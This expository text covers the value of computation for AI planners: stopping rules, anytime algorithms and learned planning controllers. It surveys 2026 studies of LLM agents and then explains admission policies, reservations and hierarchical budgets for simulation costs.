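With two actions and two possible results, calculating the value of computation (VOC) takes only a few multiplications. A real planner can choose among many computations, each with many possible results, and each result may make further computations worthwhile. Calculating the VOC then can take longer than the original decision. If the agent had to justify every computation, it would also have to decide whether to estimate the VOC, then whether that decision is worth making, and so on, so it would never start.

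Deciding whether to run another simulation can itself be modeled as a Markov decision process. Its states include the search tree built so far as well as the state of the world. Its actions include computations, and its rewards subtract a penalty for each one. An exact solution would determine when to stop, but every partly built search tree is a separate state, so this problem is usually much larger than the agent's original one. Designers therefore use a stopping rule that takes little computation to apply instead of solving it exactly.

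#### One-step estimates

Russell and Wefald suggested assuming that the agent will act immediately after the computation under consideration. The examples above make this assumption, which avoids having to consider sequences of computations.

A one-step estimate can make the agent stop too early. Suppose restarting has worked in 1 of 4 rollouts, rolling back has worked in 9 of 20 (45%), and the delay costs only $1 a minute. One more success would bring restarting to 2 of 5 (40%), still below rolling back, so an agent using a one-step estimate would stop. Two successes in a row would bring restarting to 3 of 6 (50%). The chance of that is 25% × 40% = 10%, and it would improve the decision by 5 percentage points, or $50, so the expected gain is $5. The agent would need the second rollout only if the first succeeded, so the expected cost is about 95 cents. By stopping, the agent gives up an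 expected net gain of about $4. Treating several rollouts as one computation would fix this case, but the agent would then have more possible results to evaluate.

#### Fixed rules

A designer can also set the amount of search in advance. As Wang notes, AlphaZero used 800 search steps per move in training and one-twentieth of its remaining time per move in matches. Such rules take almost no computation to apply and make resource use predictable. But the program may search as long when it has only one sensible move as when its move decides the game.

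#### Learned rules

A program can instead learn from experience when to stop, so that most of the computation for that decision happens during training. Dynamic Thinker is a tree-search agent with an extra action that ends the search. During training it loses a small amount of reward for every search step, so it learns to stop when more search seems unlikely to gain more reward than it loses.

Wang tested Dynamic Thinker on small knapsack puzzles, in which the agent picks from nine items to pack the most value under a weight limit. The best possible score is 1 before search penalties. With a penalty of 0.002 per search step, it scored 0.933 and averaged 3.0 search steps per action. The best version with a fixed search length used nine steps and scored 0.900.

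Dynamic Thinker beat the best fixed search length in most settings, but not all. In a version of the puzzle with a bonus for perfect solutions and a penalty of 0.008, it cut its search to 3.8 steps and scored 1.212, while a fixed nine steps scored 1.600. It could have used nine steps too, so training presumably failed to produce a good stopping rule.

None of these rules guarantees that the agent spends the right amount of computation. A rule works if applying it takes much less computation than the simulations it controls, and if its mistakes are small.

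### Anytime planners and performance profiles

A stopping rule is useful only if the planner has an answer ready when it stops. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). An anytime planner can return its best plan so far at any moment, and the plan tends to improve with time. Monte Carlo tree search is an anytime algorithm because it can return the action with the best results after any rollout.

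Sparse sampling works through one branch after another, so if it stops halfway it may have no estimate for some actions. A designer can fix this by running it with a horizon of one, then two, then three, and keeping the result of the last completed run. In the running example, the one-step and two-step trees add 18 + 342 = 360 simulated steps to the 6,174 of the three-step tree, or about 6%.

Dean and Boddy described such planners with a performance profile, a curve that gives the expected quality of the answer after each amount of running time. An agent can measure the curve on past problems and continue as long as the improvement expected from another second outweighs the harm of a second's delay. This comparison is a one-step estimate of the VOC, and looking up the expected improvement on the curve takes almost no computation. However, the curve is an average, so an unusual incident may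 not follow it.

Shlomo Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) distinguishes planners that can stop at any moment from contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance. Sequential halving is a contract algorithm because it divides a fixed number of rollouts into rounds. Russell and Zilberstein showed in 1991 that any contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it for one second, then two, then four, and so on. If the interruption comes just before the eight-second run finishes, the agent has spent almost 15 seconds and has only the answer from the four-second run. This method needs at most four times as long to reach the same answer as a planner that knew its deadline.

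### Diminishing returns from more samples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something close to a performance profile in *On Time, Within Budget*. Their planner, MCPP, tries to finish a workflow of language-model calls within a fixed budget and deadline. Some subtasks in the workflow must wait for others. At each point, MCPP chooses which model to use for every subtask that is ready and how many attempts to run in parallel.

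For each possible first allocation, MCPP simulates the rest of the workflow under several simple policies, such as "always use the small model and make four attempts", and counts how often the workflow finishes in time and within budget. It then carries out the best one, observes which subtasks succeeded, and plans again. Each simulation takes little compute because it uses estimated success rates and output lengths instead of calling a language model.

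The number of simulations grows quickly when more than one subtask is ready. In the mathematical-proof workflows, MCPP chooses among three pairs of models and four numbers of attempts (1, 4, 16 or 64), so a single subtask has 12 possible allocations. It tests each allocation with 12 policies for the remaining work. With 64 simulations per combination, one decision takes 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 simulated workflows. Two ready subtasks have 144 possible allocations and take up to 110,592 simulations, unless the planner discards some candidates first.

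The table shows how results changed with more simulations, given a $20 budget and a two-hour deadline. The last column is the gain over the previous row divided by the additional planning time.

| Simulations per combination | Workflows completed | Average planning time | Gain per extra second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 94.7% | 4.8 s | |
| 32 | 95.9% | 9.1 s | 0.28 points |
| 64 | 96.4% | 17.6 s | 0.06 points |
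| 128 | 96.8% | 34.5 s | 0.02 points |
| 256 | 96.9% | 67.0 s | 0.003 points |

Going from 64 to 256 simulations raised completion by half a percentage point and nearly quadrupled the planning time. If a finished workflow is worth $100, the last doubling, from 128 to 256, adds an average of 10 cents per workflow and takes 32 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if a minute's delay costs less than about 18 cents. These times are uncertain because another table in the paper gives 4.3 seconds instead of 17.6 for what appears to be the same setting.

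Extra simulations helped more when resources were tight. With a $1 budget and a five-minute deadline, completion rose from 60.8% with 16 simulations to 65.8% with 64 and 67.6% with 256. But planning with 256 simulations took almost 28 seconds, or 9% of the deadline. The published algorithm subtracts only the running time of the workflow's own calls from the time remaining. If it also subtracted planning time, some of the improvement would disappear.

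#### Why the gains shrink

Quadrupling the number of simulations only halves the error of an estimated success rate. By the standard bound that Wang and colleagues use, 64 simulations put the estimate for one combination within 17 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence, and 256 put it within 8.5. Even a planner that completes 96% of its workflows can work with margins this wide, because it only has to choose a good allocation, not know the exact chance of success. A few simulations are usually enough to tell apart two allocations that differ greatly, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal ones makes little difference.

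More simulations also can't correct wrong inputs. The team's guarantee has one error term that shrinks as the number of simulations grows, and another that stays the same because it comes from errors in the estimated success rates and output lengths. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points to the success rates, completion fell by up to 6 points. An operator with poor estimates would probably gain more from improving them than from running more simulations.

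#### A plateau below the best result

In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar plateau in simulated cash management, where an agent moves money among ten accounts to earn interest and avoid shortfalls. A trained policy proposes transfers, and a search simulates their consequences before choosing one. The team capped the search at 576, 1,152 or 2,304 simulated transitions per decision.

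The first 576 transitions substantially improved results for the two policies that chose only the transfer route and left the amount to a fixed rule. Doubling or quadrupling the cap brought no consistent further gain. In the main test, search raised the better policy's average return from −388 to −294 (higher is better).

The search may have plateaued without finding the best transfers. A conventional optimization program that planned from the same kind of forecasts reached −206. The rules for generating candidate transfers were the same at every cap, so the larger searches may have used their extra simulations on options that were no better. Before raising a budget, an operator could check whether the search is considering new options.

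#### Waiting instead of simulating

Sometimes an agent can learn more from waiting than from another simulation. Liu and colleagues analyze decisions in which forecasts improve over time while some options expire. They compare the expected gain from choosing after the next forecast with the largest possible loss from delay. If the gain is at least as large as the loss, the agent can find a best decision now by considering only the options about to expire.

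One of their examples is a shop with two suppliers. The cheaper one stops taking orders before the next demand forecast arrives, while the more expensive one still takes them afterward. If late orders cost no more than early ones, the shop should decide on the cheap order now and wait for the forecast before deciding on the expensive one. If late orders carry a high enough surcharge, it is sometimes better to place the expensive order early too. The web-service agent faces a similar choice about whether to collect more real logs, which can correct a world model's mistake when another rollout of the same model cannot.

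### Training an agent to decide when to deliberate

Language agents often follow a fixed rule, such as writing a plan before every action. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can learn to plan only when it helps. Each plan is a short text, such as an instruction to fight a skeleton and then collect iron ore, so the agent decides when to deliberate but doesn't run a world model.

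The planning advantage is the expected future reward with a new plan minus that with the existing one. The agent should plan when this advantage exceeds the cost of planning, which consists of tokens, delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. This comparison is the VOC with an added cost for instability. The agent never calculates this comparison. Training rewards the agent for its results and penalizes it for the tokens in its plans.

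Before any training, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play two games and varied how often it planned. One was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and the other involved finding a route through a partly hidden graph. In both, planning at intermediate intervals worked better than planning before every action or never planning. In the graph game, the agent that always planned retraced its steps most often. Asking the model to "plan only when necessary" didn't work reliably, because it tended to plan either every time or not at all.

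The training had two stages:

1. The 70-billion-parameter model played 1,024 games of Crafter. In each game it made a new plan at a fixed interval of between 2 and 12 steps. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned to imitate these games, including the steps where the larger model made no new plan.
2. The smaller model then played Crafter itself and improved through reinforcement learning, with the token penalty.

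The trained 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.387, versus 0.379 for the untrained 70-billion-parameter model, and generated 85% fewer tokens. The trained agent had also practiced the game, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning selectively. The better control is an agent that went through both training stages with all the plans removed from its examples. The planning agent learned faster and reached difficult goals more consistently than this control.

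Without the initial imitation stage, an agent that could choose to plan did worse than one that never planned. A higher token penalty led the trained agent to plan less often and more briefly without hurting its results much. The games paused while the agent planned, so delay had no penalty. A live system might need a separate one for it.

#### Comparing short and long reasoning from the same state

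The benefit of one extra piece of reasoning is hard to measure because it may appear many actions later. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures it directly during training. It saves the complete state of a task and continues from it twice, once with a short allowance for reasoning before the next action and once with a long one. Both copies then follow the same policy to the end. The difference in final quality shows what the longer reasoning achieved, and the difference in total processing shows whether it saved work later, for example by preventing a mistake the agent would have had to repair.

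In two of the test suites, the short allowance was 128 tokens, the long one 1,024, and the total budget for a task 8,192. Eight long allowances would therefore use up the budget of a task that can last 20 rounds. A small network, the controller, chooses the long allowance if this score is at least zero:

U = Q + 0.05G − p₁O − p₂H

Q is the predicted gain in quality from longer reasoning, and G is the predicted saving in later work. O measures how large the extra allowance is compared with the remaining budget, scaled by the share of rounds left after this one. H measures how far the budget would fall below what is needed to give every later round a short allowance. The controller learns the coefficients p₁ and p₂ during training. At the start of a 20-round task, O is 0.10. With 2,048 tokens and ten rounds left, O is 0.39, so the predicted benefit of longer reasoning must be larger to justify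 it.

The controller overcomes the regress objection in practice. It has fewer than 5,000 trainable parameters, while the language model it controls has 31 billion in most tests. It also needs a text encoder, which adds some processing, but it never runs both alternatives during a real task.

PORA's largest reported advantage is on three sets of memory tasks, where it beat the best competing method by 17 to 33 percentage points. The same agent with a fixed short allowance also beat those methods easily, so most of the advantage comes from parts of the agent other than the controller. Comparing the controller with fixed allowances in the same agent is a fairer test of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

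| Tasks | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: key-value store | 74.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| Memory: vector store | 71.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Memory: recursive summary | 79.4 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Retail customer service | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 91.8 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

PORA matched or exceeded the fixed long allowance on everything except recursive-summary memory. Several differences are tiny: one programming problem out of 126, one retail task out of 40 and two mathematics problems out of 500. The savings are clearer, with PORA using 50.6% fewer of the main model's tokens on programming and making 31.2% fewer requests on mathematics than the long allowance.

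To check whether the controller had learned something about individual situations, the researchers trained another one after shuffling the measured differences among the saved states. The new controller's success rate on programming was 65.9%, compared with 73.8% for the original. Success was also sensitive to the learned prices. On vector-store memory, halving them lowered the success rate from 81.3% to 72.9%, and doubling them lowered it to 76.1%.

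Yan and colleagues had little training data. They fitted each memory controller on at most 24 pairs, and in the last round of training for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, only two of ten pairs differed in quality. They ran each branch once, so luck could affect every comparison. The method also works only on tasks that the trainer can copy and restart, which rules out most live systems. PORA itself controls reasoning tokens, but a designer could use the same procedure to train a controller that chooses between a short and a long simulation.

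### How well agents judge this without training

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator and let them decide when to use it. They tested nine models that process text and images: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick from Meta, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so simulator errors can't explain the results.

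The models differed greatly in how often they simulated. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator at least once in 99.6% of these tasks, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. For questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1% of these questions, and GPT-5 never did.

Access to the exact simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two slightly. Maverick's fell from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5's rose from 47% to 48%. Some single tasks showed larger gains, such as GPT-5's improvement from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake. Across the study, agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. In the interactive tasks, they often planned repeatedly without making progress.

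Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered success further, though the test's rules may account for part of this. In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count toward the same limit, so an agent that simulates every action can take only about half as many real actions. Success was also lower in runs with more simulator calls, but this doesn't show that the calls caused the lower success, since harder tasks may lead an agent to simulate more.

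On the image questions, agents mostly used the simulator to confirm a guess they had already made. In the web-service example, simulating the favored action again had no value because no result could change the choice. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents propose several possibilities and simulate each one, but this helps only if the simulated outcomes differ. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may use a simulator better.

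#### Knowing how much a task will still take

To judge whether more computation is worthwhile, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could estimate this: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model first attempted a set of tasks without a budget. The researchers then replayed every run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

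The tasks were Sokoban, searching for facts, fixing software bugs and managing a warehouse. The budget limited tokens or turns in the first three, and money, time and storage space in the warehouse, so the study covers the resources used for acting as well as for thinking.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Even in the best combination, the true cost fell within the predicted range only 50.2% of the time. Models that solved more tasks weren't much better at predicting their costs. An agent that underestimates the remaining cost will overestimate the value of continuing.

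The models were slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

The predictions were still useful for stopping runs early. The researchers calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model declared its task impossible. In the table, a false alarm is a declaration of this kind made during a run that later succeeded.

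| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Early stopping lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify that loss depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and 40 of them fail. Halving the tokens used on the failed runs saves $20. If early stopping also ends three runs that would have succeeded, it loses money whenever a success is worth more than about $6.67. It is therefore better suited to cheap tasks that the agent can easily repeat than to rare, valuable ones.

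The actual savings would also be smaller because the agent uses tokens for every estimate. Lin and colleagues kept the estimates separate from the original runs for this reason, and the share of tokens saved counts only those runs. Asking for an estimate only every few turns would use fewer tokens but might delay the alarm. Early stopping saved almost no tokens on the search tasks because most runs were already short.

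Training improved judgments of feasibility much more than predictions of cost. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right 25.5% of the time about whether a Sokoban task was still feasible. Fine-tuning on examples raised this to about 90%. The ranges it predicted for the remaining cost contained the true value 10.5% of the time at first, and 47% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Estimators trained on either Sokoban or fact-finding kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on the other task. An operator who wants an agent to judge when to stop will therefore probably have to train and test it on the kind of work it will do.

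## Deciding whether a simulation may start

The models that Lin and colleagues tested usually underestimated how much a task would still take, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own judgment to protect a budget. An admission policy is a rule outside the agent. It takes a planner's request, the remaining budget and the work already running, and gives one of four answers before the first simulated step:

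- accept the request as it is
- shrink it to smaller settings
- queue it until enough budget is free
- refuse it

The policy considers only whether the system could afford the simulation if it cost as much as its settings allow.

Permission to start a simulation is different from permission to act. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that sits between a language agent and the files, programs and services it uses. The software carries out an operation only if the agent holds a right to the resource, the operation falls within the task's own limits, a policy or a person approves it, and the budget is sufficient. A large budget can't make up for a missing right, so the web-service agent may have plenty of budget to simulate a switch to the standby database and still have no permission to make the switch.

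A hard limit acts later, while the simulation runs. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that checks token usage between an agent's actions. In one of 50 trials, the monitor halted an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens after it had used 56,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that a single call can exceed the budget before such a monitor can measure the call's usage. An admission policy can refuse that call in advance, but it needs a hard limit to keep the planner within its requested settings.

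The planner's choice to stop depends on the value of computation. A planner allowed 342 simulated steps may stop after 40 because no further result would change its decision. The admission policy doesn't need this value.

### What the planner has to declare

To calculate the largest possible cost, the policy needs seven pieces of information:

| Declaration | Running example | What it determines |
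|---|---|---|
| Horizon (H) | 3 | Number of simulated steps |
| Action count (k) | 6 | Number of simulated steps |
| Sample width (C) | 3 | Number of simulated steps |
| Most tokens per step | 2,000 | Tokens and money |
| Time limit | 10 minutes | Whether the answer would come too late |
| May simulated agents plan? | No | Extra steps inside each step |
| Who pays? | The incident team's account | Which balance the policy checks |

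The token figure has to be a maximum that the software can enforce, such as a cap on the length of each response. If it were an average, an unusually long response could exceed the budget.

Planning by simulated agents is easy to overlook. If the automatic scaler plans one step ahead inside the simulation, a two-step search takes 6,498 simulated steps instead of 342. The policy can either count these extra steps in advance or require each simulated planner to submit its own request.

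A planner that doesn't build a full tree can declare its number of rollouts instead of k and C.

### The procedure

The planner also lists fallback settings that it would accept, in order of preference. The policy then works as follows:

```
ADMIT(request):
    options = requested settings, then each fallback in order

    begin atomic step      # no other request can change the balances
        free = smallest (budget - spent - reserved)
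               in the paying account and all its parent accounts
        for each option:
            cost = worst-case steps, tokens, money and time
            if cost fits within free and the time limit:
                reserve cost in the account and all its parents
                if this is the original request: return ACCEPT
                otherwise: return SHRINK to this option
    end atomic step

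    if enough budget may become free before the deadline:
        return QUEUE       # run ADMIT again when it does
    return REFUSE
```

The policy takes the worst-case number of steps from the tree-size formula and multiplies it by the maximum tokens per step. It checks each kind of resource against its own limit, because spare tokens don't help a request that would miss its deadline.

A simulation request can become outdated while it waits in the queue. If the web-service agent waits four minutes for budget, the servers may have recovered or crashed by then, so the planner should start from a fresh observation.

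### Fitting a request into 500 simulated steps

Suppose 500 simulated steps remain, worth $1 at the running example's prices. The agent asks to look three steps ahead with all six operations and three samples for each. That takes 6,174 steps, so the policy can't accept it, and waiting won't help unless someone adds to the budget. Several smaller searches would fit:

| Settings | Simulated steps | Cost | Steps left over |
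|---|---|---|---|
| H = 3, k = 6, C = 3 | 6,174 | $12.35 | does not fit |
| H = 2, k = 6, C = 3 | 342 | $0.68 | 158 |
| H = 3, k = 3, C = 2 | 258 | $0.52 | 242 |
| H = 3, k = 6, C = 1 | 258 | $0.52 | 242 |

Shortening the horizon to two keeps every operation and every sample, but the planner no longer simulates the third step. If a memory leak will bring the service down in three steps, waiting looks safe. An accurate leaf value can make up for much of the lost step. With γ = 0.9 and a leaf value accurate to within 1, the shorter horizon raises the error bound on a plan's value only from 0.73 to 0.81.

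Cutting the action count to three keeps the same horizon but requires choosing which operations to drop. If the right repair is to roll back the release and the language model ranks it fourth, the planner will never simulate it. Going from three samples to two also makes rare outcomes easier to miss. If a restart logs out every customer 10% of the time, the chance of missing this outcome is 73% with three samples and 81% with two.

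The last option keeps all six operations and all three steps, but a planner with a single-sample tree tends to overrate risky plans.

None of these fallbacks is best in general. Shortening the horizon makes sense if the leaf value is reliable, and considering fewer operations makes sense if the model ranks them well. The operator should decide the order of the fallbacks in advance, because a policy that picks the largest tree that fits the budget doesn't account for either condition.

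A policy can also limit the size of individual calls. *MeterRouter* (2026) describes a system that divides a query among several agents and chooses a language model for each. Before a call, the system calculates the lowest possible cost on each model, which is the price of the input plus the price of a minimum-length answer. It sets aside the lowest possible cost of the later steps and removes any model whose lowest cost exceeds the remaining budget. The money left over determines the maximum length of the answer. This cap keeps the call affordable but can cut the answer short. If no model is affordable for the first agent, the system blocks the query without making any call.

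### Why checking the balance isn't enough

Suppose two planners each request 342 steps at the same moment, when the balance is 500. Both requests pass, and together the planners use 684 steps. Ten planners could use 3,420. Each check is correct when it runs, but the balance doesn't yet reflect the other requests.

A reservation prevents this by subtracting the most steps a search could use in the same atomic operation as the check. The second planner then has only 158 steps available. Neither of the 258-step searches fits, so the policy can offer a one-step search, which takes 18 steps, or queue the request.

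Afterwards, settlement replaces the reservation with the amount actually used and returns the difference. If the first planner finishes after 290 steps because some of its rollouts ended early, 52 steps go back into the balance.

*Token Budgets* (2026) applies this method to single language-model calls. Its software estimates an upper bound on the call's price, adds a safety margin and reserves that amount from the budget. If the budget is too small, the software refuses the call before sending anything to the provider. After a successful call, it returns the unused part of the reservation to the budget, but it returns nothing if the call fails. The guarantee that spending stays within the budget depends on the provider reporting at least as much usage as it bills for.

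### Reservation and settlement in Agent libOS

Agent libOS uses both a simple check and a reservation. The simple check, which Zhang calls preflight, rejects operations that can't fit but sets nothing aside. It is useful for turning away hopeless requests early. An operation that passes goes through these steps:

1. The software works out exactly which resource the operation would use and runs the preflight check.
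2. In one database transaction, it checks the agent's permissions again, reserves the most the operation could use, and records that it is about to make the call. Nothing has left the machine yet.
3. Just before sending the call, it checks that nothing relevant has changed, such as a permission that someone has since withdrawn.
4. When the call ends, the software records whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome.
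5. It replaces the reservation with the measured usage.

The reservation for a language-model call covers one call and its maximum input, output and total tokens. Automatic retries count as part of the same call, so the records can be used to limit usage but not to reproduce the provider's bill.

#### When nobody knows whether a call ran

A program can crash after a provider has received a call but before the answer comes back. Agent libOS distinguishes three cases when it restarts. If it finds no record of an intended call, it treats the call as never started. If it finds a record and can establish that it never sent the call, it releases the reservation. If it may have sent the call, it records the outcome as unknown and charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement.

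The software never treats a timeout or a missing reply as proof that a call didn't run, and it doesn't automatically repeat a call that may have run. Repeating a simulated step would only use the resources twice, but repeating a real operation could, for example, refund a customer twice.

Charging the maximum makes the size of each reservation important. If the web-service planner reserves its whole two-step tree at once and crashes after sending the first few calls, it could lose all 342 steps. Reserving each simulated step separately would limit the loss to the calls under way, but the planner might then run out of budget before finishing the tree.

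Zhang tested recovery by crashing the software at six points in the process while keeping a separate record of the calls the provider received. The software passed all six tests, which required that no call reach the provider more than once. The tests don't measure how much the extra bookkeeping slows an agent down or how much useful work the reservations prevent.

### Budgets shared by parents and children

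An agent often starts other agents to do part of its work. In Agent libOS, every charge counts against the process that makes it and every process above it. Suppose an incident agent has 500 simulated steps. It starts a diagnosis agent with a limit of 400, which starts a log-reading agent with a limit of 300. If the log-reading agent uses 258 steps, the incident, diagnosis and log-reading agents have 242, 142 and 42 steps left. The log-reading agent can't start a 100-step simulation, even though both agents above it have enough steps left.

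Under this arrangement, the children's limits can add up to more than the parent has. Two children could each have a limit of 400 under a parent with 500. Whichever makes a request first could use most of the 500, but their combined use can't exceed it.

The alternative is to divide the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for language agents, a child's allowance comes out of the parent's balance immediately, so they can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so giving a child −100 steps would have raised a parent's balance from 500 to 600. Dividing the budget prevents children from using up each other's steps, but one child may run out while another has steps it doesn't need.

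An operator can check such a division before any agent starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) describes a program that goes through the whole plan of parents and children once. For each parent and each of six kinds of resources, it adds the parent's own planned use to its children's budgets and compares the sum with the parent's budget. A parent with 500 steps that plans to use 100 itself and give its children 200 and 250 would fail, because the total is 550. The check assumes that each agent stays within its budget, so it doesn't replace enforcement during the run.

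### Many agents using one service

Agents can each have enough budget and still overload a service they share. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which 11 coding agents used the same account at the same time. Three of them failed when they lost their connections, after each had used about 45,000 tokens. The team believes that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

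HiveMind is a program that passes messages between agents and the language-model provider. It combines several controls:

- An admission gate limits how many calls can run at once, and other calls wait.
- The limit rises slowly while the service responds quickly, and halves when the service slows down or returns an error.
- If at least half of recent calls fail, HiveMind rejects all calls for ten seconds and then sends one as a test.
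- Each agent has a token ceiling. HiveMind warns it at 85%, and at 100% saves its state and stops it.
- Waiting tasks go in order of priority, then estimated token cost, with the cheapest first, and then age.
- HiveMind retries failed calls itself, so the agent only notices a delay.

These limits matter to planners because a lookahead tree can produce hundreds of calls at once. By default, HiveMind allows five simultaneous calls to Anthropic's service. At nine seconds per simulated step, the 342-step search would take about ten minutes, even if no other agent were using the service. The time estimate in an admission request has to include the time calls spend waiting under the limit.

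In six simulated scenarios with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, and 0% to 18% failed with it. In a scenario with five agents, none failed either way. The comparison favors HiveMind because the simulated agents gave up at their first serious error, whereas many real programs retry. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying independently would all retry at the same time and overload the service again, but they didn't test this. In a test with two real model servers running locally, no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

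The team also switched off parts of the system in the scenario based on the original incident:

| Configuration | Agents that failed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
| No admission gate | 0 |
| No slowdown after errors | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Admission gate only | 9 |

Retrying clearly mattered most. Removing the admission gate made no difference, and the gate alone hardly helped because it did nothing about calls that failed for other reasons. The numbers are small and affected by chance. With everything on, two agents failed in the main test of this scenario and none failed in this test. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that admission control prevents connection failures, and it doesn't test whether admission control keeps agents within a budget.

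### Estimating the charge for each action

Some controllers choose one action at a time instead of approving a whole search. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by combining facts from several documents. At each step, the agent can search for evidence, look for a missing link between two facts, or answer. The controller estimates how much of the budget each action will use, chooses one, and then subtracts the amount it actually used.

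It gives every affordable action a score:

score = max(0, expected progress + structure − budget penalty) / cost

"Structure" covers signs such as a missing link or repeated searches that found nothing new. The budget penalty makes further searching less attractive as the budget shrinks. The penalty depends on the scarcer resource, so an agent with half its searches but a quarter of its tokens left counts as having used three-quarters of its budget. A few fixed rules can then override the score, for example to stop the agent from answering with little evidence.

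The budgets ranged from one search and 100 output tokens to three searches and 500 tokens. With the model Qwen3-32B, the controller reached an average F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.34 for BAVT, the tree-search method it builds on. F1 measures the overlap between the words of the given answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three models, four sets of questions and four budgets, the average gain over BAVT was 0.053. In a timing test, the controller cut the average time per question from 20.9 seconds to 15.2. Part of the improvement in accuracy comes from a final step that corrects the form of an answer, for example by adding a missing unit.

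Fang and colleagues conclude that the budget penalty matters most, but the evidence for ranking the components is weak. In one test, removing the penalty lowered average F1 from 0.52 to 0.38, while removing any one of the other three components lowered it to about 0.40, the same as BAVT. The components seem to work only in combination.

The controller's advantage was largest under tight budgets. At the smallest budget, it scored 0.16 with Qwen3-32B, while BATS, a competing method, scored 0.03. At the largest, they scored 0.59 and 0.58. The test counted every answer that exceeded a limit as a failure, which probably explains much of BATS's low score at the small budget. With a larger model, BATS or BAVT did better than the controller in several tests with larger budgets.

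An estimate of an action's resource use helps an agent choose between actions, but it doesn't guarantee that the action will stay within the budget. To guarantee that, the controller would have to reserve the maximum amount the action could use.

### When worst-case estimates refuse useful work

Reserving the maximum can leave much of a budget unused. Suppose the budget is a million tokens, and a simulated step in the running example uses 2,000 tokens on average but could use up to 8,000. The two-step search would probably use 684,000 tokens, but the policy would refuse it because its reservation would be 2.7 million.

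*Serve Now or Improve Later?* (2026) describes a scheduler with this problem. It runs background work that improves an agent system while the system serves users. It counts each task as its maximum output length plus one-sixteenth of its prompt length, and one type of work has a total limit of 1,536. Two tasks with 1,600-token prompts and a maximum output of 800 tokens each count as 900, so the second has to wait even if actual outputs of 300 tokens each would have left room for both. The paper acknowledges that this reservation can be conservative, and *Token Budgets* quantifies how far such reservations can exceed actual charges.

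#### Granting the budget in stages

A policy can admit a search one part at a time. If each simulated step reserves 8,000 tokens and settles at 2,000 before the next one starts, the two-step search fits within the million tokens. The planner can also use early results to reduce its request. After the first 18 steps, it might drop the three worst operations and continue from the nine states that the other operations lead to. The second layer then takes 9 × 18 = 162 steps instead of 324.

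The drawback of staged grants is that a search may start without enough budget to finish. If two planners share 500 steps, both can complete their first layer, but the remaining 464 steps aren't enough for both second layers, which take 324 steps each. Staged grants therefore suit anytime planners, which still have an answer from the first layer.

Yan and colleagues trained a controller to grant reasoning tokens in a similar way. The controller proposes each allowance, and separate budget rules determine how much the agent receives. Their experiments didn't involve simulated steps or compare staged grants with a reservation for the whole task.

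#### Calibrated estimates

A policy can reserve an amount that the real cost will rarely exceed, instead of the maximum. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns such amounts for language-model calls. The method divides the possible response lengths into a few intervals and estimates how likely a response is to exceed each boundary. It then picks the lowest boundary for which this probability is acceptably low after allowing for uncertainty, and uses the price of a response of that length as the cost estimate.

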